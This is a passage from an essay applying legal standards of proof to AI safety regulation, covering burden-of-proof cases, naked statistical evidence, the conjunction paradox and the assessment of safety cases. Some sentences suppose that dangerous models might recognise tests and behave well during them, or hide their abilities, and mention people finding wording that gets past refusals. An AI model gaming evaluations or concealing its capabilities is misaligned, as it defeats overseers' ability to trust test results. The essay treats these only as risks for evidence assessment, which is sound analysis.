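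*Addington* is probably the most useful of these cases for AI, because it concerned a prediction of danger based on an uncertain science. If a standard requires more certainty than the available tests can provide, the party with the burden of persuasion always loses. Requiring developers to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt would therefore amount to a ban, while requiring regulators to prove danger to that standard would permit almost everything.

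The Court extended the middle standard to family law in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982). New York had allowed its courts to permanently end parents' rights over their children on a preponderance of the evidence. The majority considered wrongly ending those rights the worse error, because the parents would lose their child for good. If a court wrongly refused to end them, the child would stay in foster care and the state could try again later. The four dissenting justices thought New York had already balanced the interests of parents and children fairly.

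AI developers can also make both reversible and irreversible errors. A developer that holds back a safe model can release it later, but one that publishes the weights (the numbers needed to run the model) of a dangerous model can't get the copies back. *Santosky*'s reasoning would support a stricter standard of proof for safety before publishing weights than before offering the model through a service that the developer can switch off.

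In *Colorado v. New Mexico* (1984), Colorado wanted to divert water from a river that farmers and others in New Mexico already used. Although no one's liberty was at stake, the Supreme Court required Colorado to justify the diversion by clear and convincing evidence, which it explained as evidence that makes the claim "highly probable". The Court reasoned that disrupting existing uses would cause certain and immediate harm, while the benefits of a new use might be speculative and distant. Colorado lost because it hadn't shown in enough detail how conservation or better planning would offset the harm.

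In *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera*, the 2025 overtime case, the Court declined to raise the standard of proof merely because a law serves an important public interest. The workers argued that employers should have to prove exemptions by clear and convincing evidence because fair pay matters to the public as well as to employees. The Court replied that the law against workplace discrimination also protects vital public interests, and courts apply the preponderance standard there. Under this reasoning, the importance of AI safety would not by itself persuade a court to raise the standard.

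It is unclear how much the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, changes decisions in practice. In *Santosky*, the Court assumed that stricter wording would impress the seriousness of the case on decision-makers. McCauliff doubted this would work if decision-makers didn't know what the words meant, and the Court had acknowledged in *Addington* that analysing how jurors understand the three standards may be "largely an academic exercise". In *Determinations of mental retardation*, 139 students read a transcript and decided whether a defendant had an intellectual disability, under either preponderance or clear and convincing evidence. Both the standard and the use of a number affected their decisions. *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* argues that many states explain the middle standard so much better than reasonable doubt that the middle standard's instructions often protect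 defendants more.

### Do serious allegations need stronger proof?

Courts in Australia and England instead used a single civil standard that could take account of how serious the case was. In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), a husband sought a divorce for adultery. Justice Owen Dixon of Australia's High Court said that a judge must be reasonably satisfied of the claim, and that whether a judge can be depends on how serious the allegation is, how unlikely it is, and how grave the consequences of the finding would be. Vague testimony might be enough for a minor matter but not for adultery.

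England's highest court took a similar approach in *Re H* (1996). A local council wanted to take three girls into care because their older sister said that their mother's partner had sexually abused her. Lord Nicholls wrote that the standard was still the balance of probabilities, the English name for preponderance. But he thought that the more serious an allegation was, the less likely it was to be true, so a court would need stronger evidence to accept it. The council lost by three votes to two. Some later judges read *Re H* as creating a "heightened civil standard" that was occasionally almost as strict as the criminal one.

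Two ideas about serious allegations had become mixed up. One is that they require more certainty, so the threshold is higher. The other is that they are less probable to begin with, so it takes stronger evidence to reach the same threshold.

The difference shows up when we work in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence multiplies the odds by the number of times likelier we would be to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. A claim that starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19, so the evidence must multiply the odds by more than 19 to make the claim more likely than not. The table gives the strength of evidence that a court would need in four situations:

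| | Claim starts at 50% | Claim starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 50% | More than 1 times | More than 19 times |
| Threshold of 90% | More than 9 times | More than 171 times |

A judge might start a serious allegation at a 5% probability because such things are rare. If the judge also raises the threshold from 50% to 90% because the allegation is serious, the evidence must be nine times as strong, measured by its likelihood ratio, as the low starting probability alone would require.

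The House of Lords separated the two ideas in *Re B* (2008), another child abuse case. Lord Hoffmann held that there is only one civil standard, more probable than not. Baroness Hale added that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of the consequences changes it. Judges may consider how likely an alleged event is, but its seriousness is a poor guide to its likelihood. Her example was an animal seen in Regent's Park, which contains London Zoo. The animal is probably a dog if it is on the grass where people walk their dogs, but it may well be a lion if it is next to the lions' enclosure and the door is open.

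The Supreme Court of Canada reached the same conclusion that year in *F.H. v. McDougall*. A former residential school pupil had sued over sexual assaults he said a supervisor committed decades earlier. The trial judge believed him, but an appeal court overturned her decision, ruling that she hadn't examined the inconsistencies in his evidence closely enough for such a serious allegation. The Supreme Court restored her decision. It said judges should always examine evidence carefully, and that no rule makes serious allegations improbable.

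Jurors may require more certainty for more serious crimes, even though the legal standard is the same. When Simon and Mahan listed fourteen crimes, the average juror required an 86% chance of guilt for murder but 74% for petty theft. Judges required 92% for murder and 87% for petty theft.

Hale's lion example is a good guide to assessing claims about AI. A reviewer should start from what she knows about the model in front of her, even though a catastrophe caused by a model may seem inherently unlikely. If the model has just outperformed expert virologists on laboratory questions, she can't infer much about it from the record of earlier, weaker models.

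Raising the threshold for serious allegations would make safety decisions worse. The grave consequences in *Briginshaw* were those of wrongly finding adultery, but when a regulator claims that a model could help someone kill thousands of people, the gravest consequences come from wrongly rejecting the claim. If a court demanded more certainty for more serious allegations, the regulator would find it hardest to prove its case against the most dangerous models. *Re H* had the same problem, since the worse the suspected abuse, the more evidence a council needed before a court would protect the child.

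## Is a high probability enough to prove a claim?

Legal probabilism is the view that a standard of proof is a threshold of probability, so any claim that is probable enough is proved. Since the 1970s, its critics have challenged it with imaginary cases in which the probability is high enough but most people would refuse the verdict.

### Gatecrashers, prisoners and a blue bus

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can identify who paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. There is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay, so it is more likely than not that he owes the money. But if the organisers can win against him on that probability alone, they can win against every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

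Charles Nesson, a Harvard law professor, imagined a prison yard in which 24 of 25 prisoners attack and kill a guard while the other takes no part. Nobody can tell which prisoner is innocent. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, which is above the 90% that judges, on average, require for proof beyond reasonable doubt, yet few people would convict a prisoner picked at random. Later writers usually use 99 guilty prisoners out of 100.

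In Laurence Tribe's version of the problem, a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest. There are no other witnesses. An 80% chance easily exceeds the civil standard, but it seems wrong for Blue Bus to lose a lawsuit just because it has more buses.

The evidence in all three cases is naked statistical evidence, meaning evidence about a group with nothing specific to the individual case.

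The bus problem comes from a real lawsuit, *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 1945. At about one in the morning, a bus forced Smith's car into a parked car in Winthrop. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit had the only franchise for a bus line on that street and had a bus scheduled on the route at the time. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, and the higher court upheld it because a private or chartered bus could have been using the street. The court said that favourable "mathematical chances" were not enough and that the jury needed an "actual belief" that the bus was the company's.

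*Smith* supports the critics less than it seems to. The opinion contains no percentages, and nobody had shown how many chartered buses used the street, so the court may simply have thought the evidence was poor.

Some scholars would accept the verdicts that most people reject. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) lists Richard Eggleston as a defender of the rodeo organisers. Krauss (2022) argues in *Statistical Evidence* that statistics alone should be enough in civil and criminal trials.

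### Mrs Prob's dog

The psychologist Gary Wells tested people's reactions in 1992 with a mock lawsuit, which Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, describes and partly repeats. A bus has killed Mrs Prob's dog. She is colour-blind too, and only the Blue Bus and Grey Bus companies use the road. Wells varied the evidence against Blue Bus:

- Traffic: blue buses make up 80% of the buses on the road.
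- Tyre tracks: the tracks beside the dog match 80% of Blue Bus's vehicles and 20% of Grey Bus's.
- Weigh station: an attendant ten minutes away logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident. His log is right 80% of the time.

Mock jurors put the chance that Blue Bus was responsible at about 80% whether they had the traffic statistics or the attendant's log, but they were much more likely to find against the company if they had the log. Wells thought that jurors rely on evidence only if deciding that the claim was false would mean rejecting that evidence. A juror who decides that the bus was grey must conclude that the attendant made a mistake, but can still believe the traffic statistics.

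*Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) tested this and other explanations in three experiments. According to Tripp, the results contradicted Wells's theory. They also ruled out a preference for human witnesses, because mock jurors were just as willing to accept a conclusion from a computer program. The explanation with the most consistent support was that people hesitate to find a defendant liable when they can easily imagine a scenario in which it is innocent. However, measures of what people imagined accounted for only part of the difference in verdicts.

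If people have this intuition mainly because some possibilities are easier to imagine than others, the experiments give us a reason to distrust it. A grey bus may be easier to picture than a careless attendant, but the two were equally likely in Wells's study.

### What might the statistics lack?

Most philosophers who write about these cases have instead tried to justify the intuition. A good justification would also have to account for DNA evidence. In a "cold hit", police find a suspect by searching a database for a match to traces from a crime scene. There is often almost no other evidence against him. An expert then testifies how rare the profile is, perhaps one person in 100 million. Although this is a statistic about a population, some American appeals courts have allowed convictions on uncorroborated matches, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*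 (2021).

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence must be causally connected to the disputed fact. A witness reports a blue bus partly because a blue bus was there, but an accident doesn't cause a company's market share. Her account fits the three imaginary cases, but Wells's mock jurors were also reluctant to rely on tyre tracks, which a bus does cause. With DNA, the culprit caused the trace, but the court still has to rely on how rare the profile is to decide whether the culprit was the defendant.

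Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) appeal to sensitivity in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. A person's belief is sensitive if they would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had been red, a fairly reliable witness would probably have said so, and the court would not have blamed Blue Bus. The company's market share would have been the same either way, so a belief based on it alone is not sensitive. Sensitivity handles DNA evidence well, since an innocent defendant would almost certainly not have matched.

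In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch and colleagues connect sensitivity to incentives and don't think courts should value it for its own sake. If the rodeo organisers can win against any spectator whether or not he paid, nobody has a reason to pay. They warn against "knowledge-fetishism", which means caring about whether a court has knowledge even when this does nobody any good. Suppose one in every hundred people convicted on statistical evidence is innocent, compared with ten in every hundred convicted on eyewitness testimony. The court would struggle to explain to the extra nine why it had preferred eyewitnesses.

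Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021), in *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, reply that incentives can sometimes favour liability based on statistics. The blue bus case may be an example. Suppose there are ten accidents a year without a useful witness, of which Blue Bus causes eight and Red Bus two. If courts reject market-share evidence, neither company pays anything. If they accept it, Blue Bus pays for all ten. If Blue Bus then retrained its drivers and halved its own accidents, it would pay for only six, so it saves the cost of every accident it prevents. Blue Bus still pays for Red Bus's accidents, which is unfair, and Red Bus has no reason to improve. But this is better than giving neither company a reason to prevent accidents.

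Martin Smith proposed in 2018 that proof requires normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if the claim being false despite the evidence would need a special explanation. If a witness says a bus was blue and it was actually red, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a lie. But if the evidence is only that 80% of buses are blue, no special explanation is needed for this one being red. Smith's account explains the intuition that a high probability alone is not proof, but it also puts cold hits in the same category as naked statistics, because two people can share a DNA profile by chance. He accepts that his arguments may require some changes to legal practice.

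Other philosophers base proof on knowledge. Sarah Moss argues that jurors must have probabilistic knowledge. In a civil case, they have to know that the claim is probable enough, not merely be right about the probability. Georgi Gardiner's version requires the evidence to rule out the relevant alternatives before a court can accept the claim. The rodeo headcount does nothing to rule out the possibility that this spectator paid. It is hard to decide which alternatives are relevant. The possibility that the bus was red and the possibility that the attendant was mistaken can be equally likely, so if only the first is relevant, something other than probability must make it so.

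Duncan Pritchard's answer is modal safety, which requires that a verdict could not easily have been wrong. Whether it could easily have been wrong depends on how little would have had to be different, not on probability. A losing lottery ticket could easily have won despite its tiny chances, and the prisoner on trial could easily have been the innocent one. Michael Pardo, a legal scholar, also prefers safety to sensitivity, but Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, doubt that safety has the value Pardo gives it. Modal safety also seems to exclude too much, since an attendant who mistakes one bus in five could easily have been wrong about this one.

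Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, reject the premise behind all these theories. They argue that American law has no general aversion to statistics and that courts exclude unreliable evidence of any kind. Besides DNA cases, they cite mail-fraud convictions in which the only proof of mailing was the office's usual practice. They also cite lawsuits over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, in which a federal appeals court required studies showing that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If a drug raises the rate of birth defects from 10 to 25 per 10,000 births, it accounts for 15 of every 25 defects, so it is 60% likely to have caused any one of them.

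English law is less settled. *Expert Evidence, "Naked Statistics" and Standards of Proof* (Ward, 2017) argues that a judge in a civil case needs to believe only that causation is more likely than not, and that epidemiology alone could in principle justify this belief. The "actual belief" test in *Smith* appears to require more.

### The probabilist reply

Probabilists point out that courts also convict innocent people on ordinary evidence. Shaviro suggests in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* that statistics may only make the risk of error more obvious. If eyewitnesses are right 90% of the time, a court that relies on them convicts about ten innocent people per hundred convictions, but it does not state this error rate in its verdicts.

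Eyewitness evidence also depends on statistics about groups. If an attendant who is right 80% of the time says the bus was blue, the chance that it was blue is 80% only if the two companies run equal numbers of buses. If 20% of the buses are blue, his report raises the chance to only 50%. The complaint that the choice of group is arbitrary also applies to eyewitnesses, as the legal scholar Mike Redmayne noted. We can group a spectator with the people at the rodeo or with people who have a history of trespassing, and we can group a witness with people who give detailed descriptions or with people who seem nervous.

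The philosophers Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan, who defend a qualified probabilism, question how much the imaginary cases prove, since we may judge statistics differently in realistic ones. For example, we might learn that Red Bus's drivers have five times as many accidents per bus. The chance that a blue bus hit Mrs Brown would then be 44%, and she would lose under the probability threshold as well. Another answer is that a court should refuse to decide on so little evidence when a party could have found more.

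Probability may also explain what is missing. In *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, Roush argues that the question is whether a court should look only at the final probability or also at likelihoods, meaning how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. An attendant who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to log a bus as blue when it is blue as when it is not, so his log has a likelihood ratio of four. A DNA profile found in one person in 100 million has a ratio of about 100 million. Mistaking that ratio for the odds of guilt is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The rodeo headcount would be almost the same whether or not this spectator paid, so its ratio is about one.

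On this view, the headcount gives the court a starting probability, and the organisers lose because they have no evidence to add to it. Christian Dahlman objects that the likelihood ratio for naked statistics can be well above one. A large number of gatecrashers might suggest that it was easy to get in without paying, which makes it more likely that any given spectator did so. Still, likelihood ratios seem to distinguish DNA evidence from the rodeo headcount better than causal connection or normic support does. They don't justify all of mock jurors' decisions, because the tyre tracks also have a ratio of four.

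### Earlier models and test prompts

Suppose 19 of a developer's last 20 AI models were harmless, and the developer argues that its new model is therefore 95% likely to be harmless. This record is naked statistical evidence, because it would be the same whether or not the new model was dangerous. The record can only provide a starting probability, which depends on which models we count. If the two largest of the 20 are the most similar to the new one, and one of them was the dangerous model, the starting probability might be 50%.

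A pass rate is evidence about the particular model tested, because that model produced the answers. Suppose it refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests in a test. If the testers drew these at random from the harmful requests that users will send, they can be 95% confident that the model will answer no more than about 0.3% of them, which could still mean 3,000 dangerous answers per million harmful requests. The calculation also fails for people who deliberately search for unusual wording that gets past the refusals.

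The likelihood ratio shows how much a pass should count. Suppose 90% of harmless models would pass a test and 30% of dangerous ones would. A pass then triples the odds that the model is harmless. If the chance of danger started at 5%, it falls to about 1.7%, which is still above the 1% threshold from the earlier release example. But if dangerous models could recognise the test and behave well during it, they would pass as often as harmless ones, and the chance of danger would stay at 5%. A pass would then be about as uninformative as the rodeo headcount, even though it came from testing this particular model.

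### Does it matter when nobody is to blame?

Much of the discomfort in these cases comes from condemning someone for what other people did. A regulator that refuses to license a model isn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Insurers charge young drivers more because of other young drivers' accidents, and few people think this condemns the careful ones. So the paradoxes give a regulator little reason to ignore statistics about similar models, especially before anyone has tested the new one.

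The argument from incentives still applies to licensing. If a regulator refused every model above a certain size, whatever its developer had done to make it safe, the rule would give developers of large models no reason to invest in safety, just as the rodeo spectators have no reason to pay for admission. A regulator could instead use the record of similar models to set the starting probability, then revise it based on evidence developers provide about their own models.

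The original bus problem could arise after an AI model causes harm. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack and deletes the records, and one company has 80% of the chatbot market. A victim who sued that company would be in Mrs Brown's position, and under *Smith* she would probably lose without better evidence of which chatbot the criminal used.

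## How is a claim with many parts proved?

The rodeo and bus cases each depend on one disputed fact, such as whose bus it was, but most lawsuits depend on several. A woman who sues a driver over a neck injury must prove that he was speeding and that the crash caused the injury. Lawyers call each of these facts an element of her claim.

Suppose the evidence makes each of the two elements 70% likely, and the elements are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true wouldn't change the probability of the other. Each element easily passes the preponderance standard. But the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, slightly less than even. The plaintiff has therefore proved every element of a claim that is probably false, a result known as the conjunction paradox.

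Adding elements makes the problem worse. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng 2013) gives an example in which three independent elements are each 60% likely, so the whole claim is only 21.6% likely. For a claim with four equally likely independent elements to exceed 50%, a plaintiff must prove each one to about 84%. With ten elements, she must prove each to about 93%. Prosecutors have the same problem, since two independent elements that are each 90% likely are only 81% likely together. Laurence Tribe seems to have been the first to describe this paradox, in 1971. L. Jonathan Cohen, who invented the rodeo case, made the paradox famous and thought it showed that ordinary probability theory doesn't apply to trials.

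### What judges tell juries

The paradox arises only if, under the law, a plaintiff wins by proving each element but loses if her whole claim is improbable. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, argue that most American courts don't state both rules. In their view, a plaintiff must prove each element, but doing so is not sufficient to win, a point the evidence scholar Dale Nance made in 1986. The woman with two elements at 70% would then lose, and there is no contradiction.

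Schwartz and Sober checked 47 sets of model jury instructions for civil cases and 45 for criminal cases, and found the paradox in 11 of the civil sets and 15 of the criminal ones. In Washington, D.C., for example, the judge tells a civil jury that the plaintiff must show each element to be more likely than not, and that if she does, "your verdict must be for" her. Most of the other instructions say that the plaintiff loses if she fails to prove any one element, but not that she wins if she proves them all. Schwartz and Sober think the list of elements works as a quick check. A story can't be more probable than its least probable part, so a juror who thinks one element is less than 50% likely can reject the claim without considering the rest.

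Schwartz and Sober's count depends on how they read the wording of jury instructions. They took "each element" to mean each one separately and "all the elements" to mean all of them together, but other scholars have read similar instructions differently. Some judges also use special verdict forms, on which the jury answers a series of questions, such as whether the defendant was negligent and whether the negligence caused harm. If the jurors answer yes to every question, the plaintiff wins, and the form has no obvious place for them to say that they doubt the story as a whole. Schwartz and Sober knew of no study showing that juries award verdicts on claims that are improbable overall.

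### When the parts depend on each other

The elements of a real claim are rarely independent. The general rule for two elements, A and B, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A is true).

A speeding car hits harder, so the crash is more likely to have caused the neck injury if the driver was speeding. Suppose there is a 70% chance that he was speeding, and a 90% chance that the crash caused the injury if he was. The whole claim is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% likely, and the plaintiff wins.

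If a claim has two elements and a juror knows only that each is 70% likely, the probability of the whole claim could be anything from 40% to 70%. It is 70% if the elements are always true or false together. If at most one of them can be false, the two 30% chances of error add up to 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that the whole claim is true.

Schwartz and Sober think that most elements support each other, as speeding and injury do. One exception is the crime of possessing a gun after a felony conviction, because a conviction is weak evidence of whether the defendant had this gun. The conviction is usually easy to prove, though, so multiplying by its probability makes little difference. Dependence between elements makes the paradox less severe, but a claim still can't be more probable than its least probable element.

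Lawyers can also divide the same claim in different ways. Some textbooks give negligence two elements and others give it four (a duty of care, a breach of the duty, causation and damage). The evidence is the same either way, so the probability of the whole claim must be too. A juror who gets a much lower probability by multiplying four numbers than by multiplying two has probably ignored how closely a duty and its breach are connected.

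### Ways out of the paradox

The simplest solution is to apply the standard of proof to the whole claim, as Nance, Schwartz and Sober recommend. If mistakes for either side are equally bad, a court that awards damages on a claim that is 49% likely to be true will do more harm than good on average. The rule may feel harsh, because a plaintiff whose claim has several elements has to prove each one to well above 50%.

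Cheng instead changes what the jury compares. He starts from the costs of error, like the threshold formula, but he weighs the plaintiff's story against the defendant's story, not against every way in which the plaintiff could be wrong. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the plaintiff wins when

P(plaintiff's story, given the evidence) / P(defendant's story, given the evidence) > 1.

If the defendant's story is only that the plaintiff's story is false, the two probabilities add up to 100%, and Cheng's test is the same as the usual 50% threshold. But he thinks that juries expect a defendant to explain what happened, and that they judge each of his alternatives separately. These are the possibilities in the neck injury case, with independent elements at 70%:

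| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| He was speeding, and the crash caused the injury | 49% |
| He was speeding, but the injury was older | 21% |
| He wasn't speeding, but the crash caused the injury | 21% |
| He wasn't speeding, and the injury was older | 9% |

The plaintiff wins under Cheng's test because her story is more probable than any single alternative. An objection is that the driver owes her nothing in any of the other three rows, which together are 51% likely.

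The test's result also depends on how much the defendant says. Schwartz and Sober give a similar example in which each of two elements is 60% likely, so the plaintiff's story is 36% likely. If the driver says only that he wasn't speeding, his story is 40% likely and he wins. If he adds that the plaintiff's injury was older, his story falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and he loses. It seems wrong for a defendant to lose because he disputed more of the claim.

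Kevin Clermont, a law professor at Cornell, argues in *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) that courts should use a logic in which statements can be partly true. The whole claim then gets the value of its weakest element, so two elements at 70% give 70%. This logic works well for vague categories, since a badly drawn circle can be 90% circular and a driver can be somewhat careless. But whether the injury existed before the crash is not a matter of degree. Schwartz and Sober object that Clermont's examples work only because he treats an element that is probably true as if it were certain. His rule also gives the wrong answer for simple games of chance. It puts the probability that two fair coins both land heads at 50%, when the correct figure is 25%.

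In *Trial by Traditional Probability, Relative Plausibility, or Belief Function?*, Clermont (2015) draws on a theory in which jurors can leave some of their belief uncommitted when the evidence is thin. A juror might put 30% of her belief in the claim and 10% in its denial, and leave 60% uncommitted. Clermont would have her ignore the 60% and find for the plaintiff, because 30 is more than 10. The theory usefully separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. But a reviewer who used the same test for an AI model could declare it safe while most of her belief was still uncommitted.

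### How jurors actually decide

Jurors seem to reason by building a story rather than by multiplying probabilities. In the 1980s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors turn the evidence into an account of what happened, fill in gaps from their general knowledge, and then choose the verdict that fits that account best. According to this story model, jurors are more confident in a story if it accounts for most of the evidence, is coherent and has no good alternative.

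Pennington and Hastie tested the model in a 1988 experiment with a recorded summary of a real murder trial. The defendant had stabbed a man after a quarrel at a bar and said it was self-defence. All the students who took part heard the same evidence, but the researchers varied its order. In story order, a side's evidence followed the events as they happened. In witness order, it followed the testimony at the original trial, which jumped around in time. These are the shares of students who voted guilty:

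| | Defence evidence in story order | Defence evidence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution evidence in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution evidence in witness order | 31% | 63% |

When both sides used the same order, about six in ten students voted to convict. The conviction rate was 78% when only the prosecution's evidence came as a story, and 31% when only the defense's did. This is good evidence that people judge by stories. It is also a reason for caution, because the order of the evidence has nothing to do with whether the defendant was guilty. A developer that presents the only connected account of its AI model's safety might have the same advantage as a prosecution that presents the only story.

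### Relative plausibility

Some scholars think the law should be understood in the same way. Ronald Allen, a law professor at Northwestern University, proposed in 1986 that juries in civil cases compare the plaintiff's account with an equally specific account from the defendant. He and Michael Pardo developed the idea in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation* (2008). Under their theory, called relative plausibility, fact-finders compare explanations instead of computing probabilities. An explanation is better if it is consistent, covers more of the evidence and needs fewer special assumptions. Allen and Stein defend the theory partly because it matches how people naturally reason.

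Under the preponderance standard, the side with the better explanation wins. Pardo suggests that clear and convincing evidence requires an explanation that is clearly and convincingly better than the other side's. Allen says that proof beyond reasonable doubt requires the prosecution to leave no plausible account in which the defendant is innocent.

Pardo and Allen answer the conjunction paradox by arguing that the jury first chooses the best explanation of all the evidence, then checks whether that explanation contains every element of the claim, without multiplying probabilities. Schwartz and Sober reply that this is just the whole-claim rule in different words, and that the rule works equally well with a 50% threshold. They return to the point in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, a response to Allen and Pardo's later defence of the theory, *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* (2019).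 *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* claimed that evidence scholars were abandoning probability for explanation.

It isn't clear what plausibility means if it doesn't mean probability. Pardo has illustrated the theory with a plaintiff's story that is 40% likely and a defendant's story that is 20% likely. He and Allen have also said that simpler explanations may be more likely because they can go wrong in fewer places, which is an informal version of the multiplication rule. If plausibility is a rough judgement of probability, the paradox comes back. Otherwise, the theory's defenders have to explain why a court should prefer a plausible story to a probable one. Adding a motive and a few vivid details can make a story more convincing but less probable, because each added detail might be false.

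The theory also has trouble when both stories are poor. In Pardo's example, the plaintiff's story is 40% likely to be true and the defendant's is 20% likely, so the plaintiff wins despite a 60% chance that her story is false. The philosopher Larry Laudan pointed out that a jury must give a verdict even when neither side has a good explanation, so a plaintiff with the better story wins even if no scientist would accept it.

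Pardo and Allen allow jurors to construct explanations that neither side offered, and to combine several alternatives. This makes mistakes less likely, but the more alternatives jurors combine, the closer they get to asking whether the plaintiff's story is more likely than not. Schwartz and Sober imagine a man who blames a cholesterol drug for his stroke. The manufacturer offers no other cause and argues only that the man's experts used unreliable methods. The jury may find for the manufacturer, yet "nobody knows what caused the stroke" is hardly an explanation. Clermont adds that a defendant is legally entitled to say nothing and still win.

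Jury instructions give mixed support to the theory of relative plausibility. Of the 47 civil sets that Schwartz and Sober examined, 17 asked jurors to compare the two sides, 21 used a threshold such as "more likely than not", and the rest were ambiguous. None of the criminal sets defined reasonable doubt as a comparison between two explanations. Relative plausibility seems to describe how jurors think well, but a threshold is better for controlling how often they are wrong.

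### Ten sub-claims in a safety case

A safety case usually has many more parts than a lawsuit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure, in which a developer divides the main claim into sub-claims and supports each with evidence.

Suppose a safety case has ten independent sub-claims, and the reviewer is 95% sure of each. Her confidence in the whole case should be 0.95^10, or about 60%. Each sub-claim is above the 90% that judges associate with proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the whole case barely passes the preponderance standard. With four more sub-claims at 95%, it would fail. To be 95% sure of the whole case, she would have to be about 99.5% sure of each of the ten sub-claims.

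Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this kind of calculation on a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The claim was that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It had three sub-claims:

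- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five more days.
- Staff take the model offline within one day after that.

The argument also relied on four supporting assumptions, such as that there would be no delay between the steps, which made seven components in all. Barrett and colleagues assigned invented confidence levels to the components, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three sub-claims, and combined them in two ways. The product method multiplies the confidence levels, which assumes that the components are independent, and it gave about 20%. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt about each component and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts came to more than 100%, so the result was zero.

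Every component needed about 99.3% under either method for this small part of the case to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard, and the complete safety case would have many more components.

They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding up the doubts doesn't require it. The sum gives the lowest possible confidence for any relationship between the components, like the 40% in the neck injury case. For the ten sub-claims at 95%, the lowest possible figure is 50% and the highest is 95%. The true figure could be near the top if the sub-claims share a weakness, such as all depending on the model not hiding its abilities during tests. There might then be a single 5% chance that all ten are false, rather than a separate 5% chance for each. A reviewer can't tell which figure is right without knowing why each sub-claim might fail.

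Both methods also give a lower calculated confidence when a developer writes down an assumption that everyone else left unstated. The assumption counts as another doubt, even though stating it improves the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the result upward to correct for this, but Barrett and colleagues note that such adjustments are subjective.

Two other methods could help, though they are more complicated. Bayesian networks let assessors specify how the probability of one claim depends on others. Dempster-Shafer theory, the mathematics behind Clermont's belief functions, separates doubt caused by missing evidence from disbelief. Both can represent a case where either of two arguments would be enough. If the arguments are independent and each is 80% likely to be sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. This gain disappears if the same mistake would defeat both,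 and safeguards that seem separate often fail together.

More complicated methods need more numerical estimates. Barrett and colleagues suggest getting these from several language models acting as a panel of experts. Others could inspect the models' reasoning and reproduce their estimates, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues also report a survey in which 19 safety practitioners discussed numerical confidence methods. Thirteen had a negative opinion, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the final percentage means little by itself and is mainly useful for comparing versions of an argument or finding its weakest points. On that advice, a regulator shouldn't license a model merely because its safety case scores above 95%.

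### A rival account of how the system could fail

Under relative plausibility, the reviewer would instead compare the developer's account of why the model is safe with someone else's account of how it could cause a disaster.

Barrett and colleagues already want outside critics to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of a safety case. In their example, the developer has successfully rehearsed taking the model offline, but there is evidence that staff wouldn't follow the procedure under pressure. A defeater like this weakens one step of the argument, whereas a rival account has to connect several failures into an explanation of how the harm would happen.

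Suppose a model does badly on a set of hacking tests, and the developer explains this by saying the model can't hack. To offer a rival explanation, a critic would have to say which ability the tests missed and why, who could use it, and how they would get past the safeguards. Replying that tests sometimes miss things isn't enough. She might argue that the testers gave the model poor tools and that a criminal group would give it better ones. The reviewer can check this by repeating the tests with better tools. If the scores rise sharply, the critic's explanation is the better one.

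If no critic has the access and time to build a rival account, the developer wins the comparison by default, even if its own case is weak. Lee and colleagues describe safety cases that use a different kind of comparison to argue that a new system is no riskier than an existing one. This comparison could be useful, but it doesn't require anyone to work out how the new system might fail.

Even with a good critic, choosing the more plausible account would be too lenient. Suppose the developer's account is 50% likely to be true, the critic's account of a disaster is 5% likely, and the other 45% covers possibilities that nobody has described. The developer would win easily, even though a 5% chance of disaster is five times what would justify holding the model back, given the losses in the earlier release example.

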